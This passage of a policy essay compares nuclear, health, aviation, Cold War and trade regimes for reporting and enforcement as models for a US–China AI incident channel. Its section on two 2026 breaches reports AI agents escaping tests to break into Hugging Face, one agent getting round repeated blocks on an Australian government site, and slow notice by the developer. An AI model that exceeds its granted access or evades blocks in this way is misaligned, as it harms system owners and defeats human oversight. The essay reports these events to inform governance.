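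States that report promptly can also suffer for it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021. Within days Britain, the United States and many others had stopped flights from southern Africa, against WHO's advice, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in sequencing viruses. Under the regulations, a state that goes beyond WHO's advice in this way must give its reasons, but it faces no penalty.

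In June 2024, governments amended the regulations to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and to set up a committee to help members carry out their duties. They dealt separately with vaccine shares in the Pandemic Agreement. The amendments took effect in September 2025, except for countries that had rejected them, including the United States. The 24-hour rule and the four questions remain, and there is still no penalty for reporting late.

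### Aviation and blame

Since 1951, an annex to the Chicago Convention has set out what states do after an air accident. It defines an accident as an event, between the first person boarding and the last one leaving, in which somebody dies or is seriously hurt, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. The state where it happens must quickly notify the states that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft, and each of them may send a representative to the investigation. Investigators should publish first findings within 30 days and, if they can, a final report within a year.

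The sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents. Police and courts can still seek to assign blame in separate proceedings, but they normally cannot use cockpit recordings. A court or similar authority can release a recording only if it decides that doing so matters more than the harm to future investigations. The reasoning is that pilots will say as little as possible if they expect their words to be used to convict them.

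People who report near misses need even more protection, since nobody else may know what happened. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a hillside near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way of telling other airlines. In response, the American aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1976, run by NASA. NASA cannot punish anyone, and it removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty.

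The accident rules work less well when the state leading the investigation caused the crash. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, and denied it for three days. Iran also led the investigation, because the crash happened on its territory.

A prompt warning may not be enough even when everyone cooperates. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing and the American regulator warned airlines within two weeks that a faulty sensor could make the aircraft push its own nose down. The regulator estimated internally that, without a correction, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

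### Warnings between Cold War rivals

Airlines want to know why other airlines' aircraft crash. The United States and the Soviet Union had far less reason to help each other than airlines do, but they set up arrangements for warning of accidents that remained in place after the Soviet Union dissolved.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for emergencies. They chose a teleprinter over a telephone so that translators could take care with each message. Operators tested the link every hour. War on the Rocks (2026), a magazine on defence policy, recounts how the line helped prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in June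 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American jets heading for the area were going to help the ship, not join the war.

Leaders choose what to send over the hotline, but a separate 1971 agreement required each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships shadowed each other at close range and sometimes collided, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 requires captains to keep clear of the other side's ships, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at those ships, and to use agreed signals to show their intentions. The two navies report incidents to each other through their attachés and meet every year to review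 them.

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in 1985. It had survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the collapse of most other cooperation. Both sides had ships and crews to lose, and neither gave up an advantage by keeping the agreement, because it did not limit the size of their fleets. Each navy could see how the other behaved, so the agreement needed no inspectors. Naval officers ran the meetings, away from publicity. The agreement did not stop all incidents, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

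Regular use also kept the Cold War channels in working order. According to War on the Rocks, the two governments set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987 and extended them to cover cyber incidents in 2013. President Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

China and the United States also have a 1998 maritime agreement, but it has been much easier to interrupt. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that meetings stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. During that gap, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has closed such channels in protest, whereas Soviet leaders mostly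 kept them open when relations were bad.

### Two AI breaches in the summer of 2026

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests reached Hugging Face on 11 July 2026. They used login credentials for the company that were exposed on the public internet, along with weaknesses in its systems. Over the next two days, they ran code on 41 of its machines, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

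OpenAI noticed the breach on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an autonomous AI system. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reported that leading American models refused to process the attack data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face analysed it with a Chinese model.

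Both companies are American, and OpenAI gave notice within a day of understanding what had happened. Australia had to wait much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got round repeated blocks on an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. The agency told Australia's signals intelligence directorate on 15 September.

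OpenAI sent the email to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the company attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

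The email came 84 days after the breach, because OpenAI took 54 days to notice it and 30 to investigate. Under a rule like the one for disease, which allows 48 hours to assess and 24 to report, the email would have gone out by 14 August. This would have removed most of the 30 days but none of the 54. Australia had no equivalent of the Swedish radiation alarm. To shorten the 54 days, developers would have to check the records of what their agents do much sooner, and the owners of the systems that agents enter would have to get better at noticing them.

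Chinese developers have had smaller incidents. In October security researchers detected a fleet of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent trying to get information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but denied that anyone had directed it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). The way OpenAI was treated after it came forward probably hasn't encouraged them to disclose incidents.

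### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it in Washington a few days later, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

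Trump made clear that the arrangement was limited, telling reporters "I'm not looking to open it up" because he thought the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. War on the Rocks notes that the channel would not restrain either country's AI development and involves no verification. That may help it last, since the 1972 naval agreement did not restrain the fleets either.

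The November meetings added little to the channel. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent emphasized a military agreement, saying the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than a 2024 US-China understanding, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

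The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next round. But in December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear.

The table sets the channel beside the older systems.

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Air accidents | US–China AI channel |
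|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Release that may cross a border and matter there | Yes to two of four questions | Death, serious injury, major damage or missing aircraft | Not published |
| Duty | Binding | Binding | Binding, though states may declare differences | Political promise |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | Minimum delay | Not published |
| Recipient | IAEA and affected states | WHO | ICAO and the states connected with the aircraft | Not published |
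| Protection for those who report | None | Limits on travel and trade bans, often ignored | Investigation separate from blame | None announced |

The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) calls a hotline without a threshold for using it "a telephone that nobody knows when to pick up". It argues that the 1963 line worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 1963 agreement did not define an emergency either. Leaders who are already worried can use a hotline without a threshold, but officials who have just learned of a strange event in one of their own country's laboratories do not know whether they must call the other side.

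Experts differ on where the threshold should be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American public broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

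A short set of questions, like the one for disease, might work better than a single threshold. Officials could ask whether the harm is serious, whether the system did something its developer did not expect, whether it has reached computers abroad, and whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack. If two yeses required a call, the Australian breach would qualify on the second and third questions, but so would many trivial cases of agents straying onto foreign websites. The governments would have to adjust the test as they learned which calls were worth making.

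The question about mistaken attacks matters most between these two countries. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents entered sensitive systems. Johnson's 1967 message about the jets solved a similar problem, but he knew where they were going. A government can give that assurance about a company's agents only if the company has told it what they are doing.

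Triolo therefore thinks that both governments first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control generally counts only if someone is killed or injured, so the Australian breach would probably not have qualified. China has required companies since late 2025 to report serious cyber incidents on their own networks within hours. This would help if a Chinese network were the victim, but less if a Chinese developer's agents broke into someone else's network.

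A nuclear regulator knows whom to ask because it has licensed every reactor in its country. AI companies also have more to lose by reporting, because an honest account of how an agent escaped may reveal an unrepaired weakness and how capable the agent is. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information. They could start by sharing very little, since the first caller only needs to say that the event is an accident, where it is happening and how to stop it.

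The channel also depends on wider relations between the two governments. According to UDN, officials have been preparing the AI dialogue within the trade talks, and Bessent and He lead both. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the United States tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Naval officers kept the 1972 agreement going because they had their own routine. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case for AI in *Before the first AI crisis*, arguing that the two governments need to talk regularly.

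Other countries would hear nothing through this channel. The call led by Finland and Norway asks governments to report serious incidents to one another, but neither the United States nor China has signed it. Australia, which has signed it, learned about its own breach from an email.

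## Responding to breaches, and what enforcement achieves

After the Australian breach, the prime minister could complain to OpenAI, but no international body could rule on the matter or impose a penalty. When a state breaks nuclear, chemical, financial, aviation or trade rules, other governments may take the case to the UN Security Council, restrict the offender's access to their markets, or win the right to tax its exports.

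| Response | Who decides | What a breach can cost | Who tends to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council sanctions | Nine of the Council's 15 members, with no veto | Most foreign trade and finance | Permanent members and governments they protect |
| Money-laundering lists | Members of the Financial Action Task Force, by consensus | Dearer banking and less foreign capital | Large economies |
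| US aviation ratings | The US regulator alone | New routes to the United States | Countries whose airlines don't fly there |
| Trade retaliation | World Trade Organization panels and arbitrators, then the winning government | Tariffs equal to the harm done | Since 2019, most losers who appeal |

### Referral to the Security Council

The IAEA cannot punish a state that breaks its safeguards agreement. The agency's board can report the state to the Security Council, which can order all UN members to impose sanctions unless one of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) vetoes the order.

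North Korea went through this procedure twice. According to the IAEA, it refused a special inspection in February 1993, the agency's board referred it to the UN Security Council on 1 April, and the Council called on it to comply on 11 May. In March North Korea had given the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires for withdrawal, but it suspended the notice a day before the period ended. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said it would be out of the treaty the next day.

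The board referred the case again that February. PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003) reported that the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, said North Korea's "chronic non-compliance" had "backed the agency into a corner". China and Russia preferred talks, and the Council passed no resolution for more than three years. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and added more after another test in 2009. The International Peace Institute (2010) noted that North Korea was still the only member to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

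The sanctions became severe after further tests in 2016 and 2017. By South Korean estimates, North Korea's exports fell by more than four-fifths in 2018, to about $240 million. North Korea kept its weapons, and the sanctions have since weakened. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed renewing the UN panel that tracked violations. Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a substitute outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT).

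The team's latest report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), uses material from its member governments and public sources to examine the workers North Korea sends abroad in breach of Council resolutions. The workers earned the country an estimated $450 million to $800 million in 2025, mainly in China and Russia, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026). Even the lower figure is well above the country's total recorded exports in 2018. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026) reported that the United States had asked the Council to restore the old panel, while China and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions. In October North Korea said sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear-armed state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing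 anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

Russia protected Syria on the UN Security Council from the start. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, and the Council warned that it would impose measures if Syria broke its promises. UN and OPCW investigators later found that government forces had kept using chemical weapons. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and that November Russia ended the investigators' mandate by vetoing its renewal. The OPCW's members then authorised the organisation to identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote there.

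Wasil (2024) concludes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that enforcement of this kind depends on the great powers. He notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation into American allegations that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. Any of the main parties could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore help restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The procedure prevented Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions' return, but it could not secure their cooperation, and they refused to recognise the sanctions.

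### Losing access to a market

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, has about 40 members and no treaty. It issues 40 recommendations for combating money laundering and terrorist finance. Officials from other countries check whether a state has passed the necessary laws and whether the laws work. The members put states with serious gaps on a "grey list" and the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a "black list".

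Banks impose most of the penalty, because they examine payments from listed countries more closely or refuse them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduces foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Pakistan, which spent more than four years on the list from 2018, rewrote its financial laws and jailed Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

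*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which takes the FATF as one of its models, reports that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. It adds that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. Large economies also have less to fear from the FATF. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States their lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF never listed the country. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 without putting Russia on either list.

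The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides alone whether a foreign government supervises its airlines to ICAO standards. If the government fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after Mexico had changed its aviation law. During those 28 months, Mexican airlines could not expand in their most important foreign market, while their American competitors could. A downgrade has almost no effect on a country whose airlines do not fly to the United States.

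Foreign regulators don't rate the FAA in this way, but they can stop trusting it. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. The European regulator then did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again, though it would once have relied largely on the FAA's. Boeing could not sell the aircraft worldwide until several foreign regulators were satisfied. This is one of the few cases in which loss of market access has put real pressure on an American industry and its regulator.

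### Trade rulings and retaliation

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 with much stronger procedures than the GATT, the trade agreement it replaced. Under the GATT, the losing government could block the ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once in almost fifty years. At the WTO, a panel's ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser doesn't comply, arbitrators calculate the harm, and the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods by up to that amount.

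The two largest economies have both dropped trade restrictions after losing cases under this system. President George W. Bush lifted his tariffs on imported steel in December 2003, weeks after the WTO's appeals body ruled against them and with the EU ready to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports. China abolished its export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, after losing a case in 2014.

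Smaller countries that win trade disputes have less leverage. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua and Barbuda retaliate, up to $21 million a year, against American restrictions on online gambling. Tariffs would have raised prices for Antiguans without doing much harm to American exporters, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend protection of American copyrights and patents instead. The United States still did not change its law.

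Because retaliation is limited, a country may also find it worthwhile to break the rules and pay. Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies, and in 2009 it gained the right to retaliate by more than $800 million. The United States avoided retaliation by agreeing to pay a Brazilian cotton fund about $147 million a year, while keeping most of the subsidies.

The WTO's appeals body needs three judges to hear a case. The United States, which accused the judges of exceeding their powers, blocked every new appointment from 2017, and in December 2019 only one judge remained. A government that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the appeals body cannot hear the case. The United States did this after a panel ruled in December 2022 against its 2018 tariffs on steel. The EU, China and others set up a substitute appeals procedure in 2020, and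 more than 50 WTO members now belong to it, but the United States does not.

### Do states break rules on purpose?

These penalties matter most if breaches are usually deliberate. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that they rarely are, and that governments generally keep their treaties because they agreed to them after long negotiation, feel obliged to keep them, and have officials who follow established rules by routine. Chayes and Chayes offered this as a working assumption. They did not think anyone could measure compliance in general, since nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan.

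Chayes and Chayes gave three usual reasons why states appear to breach treaties. The text may be unclear, the state may lack the money or officials to carry it out, or the change the treaty demands may take longer than expected. They argued that sanctions are the wrong remedy for any of these, and are costly and hard to organise. They preferred clearer rules, help for states that struggle to comply, and enough openness for members to question one another.

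The ozone treaty partly supports their view. Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time, and foreign donors paid it to close the factories by 2000. But other members restricted its CFC exports in the meantime, so Russia faced a penalty as well as an offer of help.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may only mean that treaties ask for little. They imagined a school board member who hears equally few wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three-quarters, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. States may likewise choose treaties that they can keep without enforcement.

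Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper treaties need heavier punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 a year to each of two countries, and either can make a one-time gain of 15 by cheating before the other notices and stops complying. If a benefit loses 5 per cent of its value for each year of delay, a country that cheats loses 9.5 when the treaty is suspended for one year, which is too little to deter it, and 18.5 when it is suspended for two, which is enough. Now suppose a deeper treaty is worth 20 a year and the gain from cheating is 60. A three-year suspension takes away only 54, so the punishment has to last four years.

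In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts them by 5 per cent can be enforced with a punishment lasting only two periods, but even the threat of a permanent return to the old tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. To deter cheating, the punishment has to exceed what the cheating country gains, regardless of the harm to others. The WTO's rule failed to end the cotton subsidies because it ties punishment to that harm instead.

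The historical evidence comes largely from arms control. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have let each superpower's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more of its members, and members cheated. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons each, despite a limit of 33,000, and Japan and Italy had cruisers 20 per cent heavier than announced. The builders knew what their ships weighed, so they could not blame ambiguity in the treaty.

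Downs and colleagues admitted that the treaties that ended the Cold War made deep cuts in weapons without provisions for punishment. But they argued that the Soviet Union was collapsing, and that the cuts may not have gone much beyond what it would have done anyway. That is plausible, but it shows how hard their theory is to refute, because if a deep treaty survives without enforcement, the theory's defenders can always say that it was shallow after all.

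Some evidence could separate the two views:

- Researchers could estimate depth before a treaty takes effect, from trends or official forecasts. If states kept deep treaties without enforcement as well as they keep shallow ones, Chayes and Chayes would be right.
- Researchers could look at who breaks clear rules. If poor and badly administered states account for most breaches, incapacity is the likelier cause. In the Gothenburg Protocol, a 1999 treaty on European air pollution, the text was clear, members had enough time, and states with more political capacity complied no better, which counts against Chayes and Chayes.
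- Enforcement could change while the rules stay the same. If enforcement matters, breaches of costly rules should increase once it stops.

The WTO has come close to this last test since its appeals body stopped working. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on nearly all its trading partners, far above the levels it had promised, while most other members kept their tariffs close to what they had agreed. The US increases support Downs and colleagues, and the other members' compliance supports Chayes and Chayes. But the United States, which broke the rules most openly, had also disabled the appeals body, and it may have wanted to be free of the rules and the appeals body for the same reasons.

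### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure whether treaties work. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured the effect of a treaty among more than two countries, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. It pooled the 82 higher-quality studies. Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, an interview with one of the researchers, gives the number of treaties as 53.

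The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade flows to child deaths, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and compared six fields. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect overall. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour.

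For the five weaker fields, the study compared four features of treaties: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement such as financial penalties or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results, which counts against Chayes and Chayes, who relied heavily on transparency. But effects were largest around the time of signing and smaller after ratification. This suggests that treaties work partly by changing what governments expect of one another, which is closer to Chayes and Chayes's view.

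The method has serious limits. A z-statistic mixes the size of an effect with the precision of its measurement. An effect of 4 with a standard error of 2 and an effect of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2 both score 2, though the first is ten times larger. Customs offices record trade in detail, while few governments record torture, so trade treaties may look better partly because their effects are easier to detect. Failing to find a measurable effect also doesn't show that treaties do nothing.

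Selection affects the result on enforcement too. Penalties are not assigned to treaties at random, and governments may accept them mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more powerful than it is. The study plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, also defined enforcement broadly, counting "naming and shaming" alongside fines. But the plan shows that the team decided to examine enforcement before it had the results, so the finding is less likely to have come from searching for a statistically significant result.

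An average can also hide effects in particular countries. The political scientist Beth Simmons argued in 2009 that human rights treaties help most in countries partway to democracy, where citizens and courts can use them against the government. If she is right, including stable democracies and harsh dictatorships in the average would dilute the effect.

Hoffman wanted negotiators to put enforcement into the revised health regulations, the Pandemic Agreement and a planned treaty on plastic pollution. Governments finished the first two without penalties for breaches, and the plastics talks broke up in August 2025 without an agreed text. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* accepts the review's finding and concedes that a treaty on vaccine distribution would be hard to enforce, but still calls it essential. For AI, I take the review as a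 reason to doubt declarations that signatories can ignore without consequence, but as weak evidence about how much any particular penalty would achieve.

### Chip controls

The US controls on exports of advanced chips, which began in October 2022, are the strongest economic pressure in AI so far. The Netherlands and Japan have since restricted sales of chipmaking machines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why such controls have force. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of controlled nuclear equipment, whereas many of the steps in making advanced chips are each carried out by only one to three companies. Chips also go out of date quickly, so stockpiling them protects a country only briefly.

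The controls apply to China because it is a rival. They do not enforce any rule about AI safety, so China could not end them by supervising its developers more strictly. Belfield proposes to change this with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries where an international agency had approved the oversight of frontier training. Similarly, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards on it.

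The main objections Belfield names are that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, divide the world into those who may have the technology and those who may not, and further strain relations with China. He replies that the existing controls already do these things and give China no way out. But he also expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, and a country is unlikely to trust its rivals to judge whether it has earned their chips.

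American policy has also been too changeable to work as a penalty. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue, and in November 2026 his government tightened its limits again. China can also apply pressure. After it announced sweeping controls on rare earths in October 2025, both governments suspended their newest restrictions within weeks. No comparable group of suppliers restrains the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

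### What the EU can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can enforce the EU's AI rules without any government's consent. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, a year before the enforcement powers began, but Meta refused.

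A developer can still avoid the EU's AI Act by not releasing its models in Europe. Meta withheld some models there in 2024, citing uncertainty about European rules. The Act also excludes military uses and does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and tests, so the company could argue that the Act did not cover their actions.

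The Commission has power over companies but not over their governments, and the United States has tried to protect its companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limits on American chips on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The United States could therefore withhold chips from countries because of their regulations, whereas Belfield would use chips to reward regulation.

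### Trading only with certified countries

Trager and colleagues propose a general system for enforcing standards through market access. States would create an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards, assess countries against them as the FATF and ICAO do now, and certify those that meet them. To qualify, a country would have to license developers of frontier models and operators of large data centres, and show that it enforces the licences. Members would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

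Certifying countries has an advantage over certifying products because a national regulator can supervise training and internal testing, which a check at the point of sale would miss. Each regulator would also inspect the companies in its own country, so developers would not have to show their methods to officials from rival states. Smaller countries could pay the organisation to do the monitoring for them.

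The proposal's most original feature addresses free riding, which weakens sanctions because each government would rather leave them to others. Trager and colleagues would make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that stopped enforcing them would lose its own access, so members could avoid enforcement only by acting together. But if a large market left, others might follow, and the system could fall back to voluntary restrictions or collapse.

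Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an uncertified model had helped to design a car or write its software. Trager and colleagues point to digital methods of recording where a product came from, but those work only if producers cooperate or somebody can check the records. Some of the groundwork exists in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies that scores countries on whether they recognise one another's certification and can enforce rules against foreign AI providers.

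World trade law would probably allow such restrictions, since it lets governments protect safety and their essential security interests. If a country challenged them at the WTO and won, the other side could still leave the dispute unresolved by appealing the ruling.

The global minimum tax gives reason to doubt that this could bind the United States. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax. If a company's home government failed to collect it, other countries could collect the difference from the company's branches on their territory. The deal resembles Trager and colleagues' idea, because staying out would not have spared American companies. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal as soon as he returned to office, according to a comment in IPS Journal. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors,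 and in June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies.

Market access would have even less effect between the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China, so neither would lose many customers there if the United States lost its certificate. Chinese developers would lose more in the United States, but people can download many of their models for free. Companies from both countries want to sell in Europe, India and the Gulf. If those markets jointly required certification, developers would probably press their own governments to qualify, as airlines do when the FAA downgrades their country. This pressure would affect commercial models but not military ones.

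Either country could veto Security Council action against it. Neither government would therefore face a reliable outside penalty for breaking an AI agreement with the other. The remaining punishment is the one in Downs and colleagues' model, in which the other side stops complying too. Suppose both had agreed to delay training beyond some level. If one broke the agreement, the other could start its own training run as soon as it found out, because its chips would still be in place. That threat should deter a breach that gives a lead of a few weeks, but it would be much weaker against one that stays hidden for a year or gives the cheat an advantage its rival cannot make up.

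## What the regimes leave uncovered, and why states leave them

Inspections and penalties can enforce only rules that exist, and only against states that have accepted them. The regimes leave four kinds of gap. A subject may have no binding rules, or important countries may stay outside the rules. Several bodies may deal with the same subject, with none having final authority. And companies may make the important decisions while the rules address only governments.

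### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Whoever switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A drone that a pilot steers from a distance is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. The ordinary law of war applies to all autonomous weapons, so an attacker still has to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, but no treaty specifically limits these weapons.

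Governments have been discussing such limits since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts adopted by consensus its report on three years of work, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The draft they discussed in the spring, quoted by ThePrint, called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The experts agreed on elements of a possible agreement but not on whether it would be binding.

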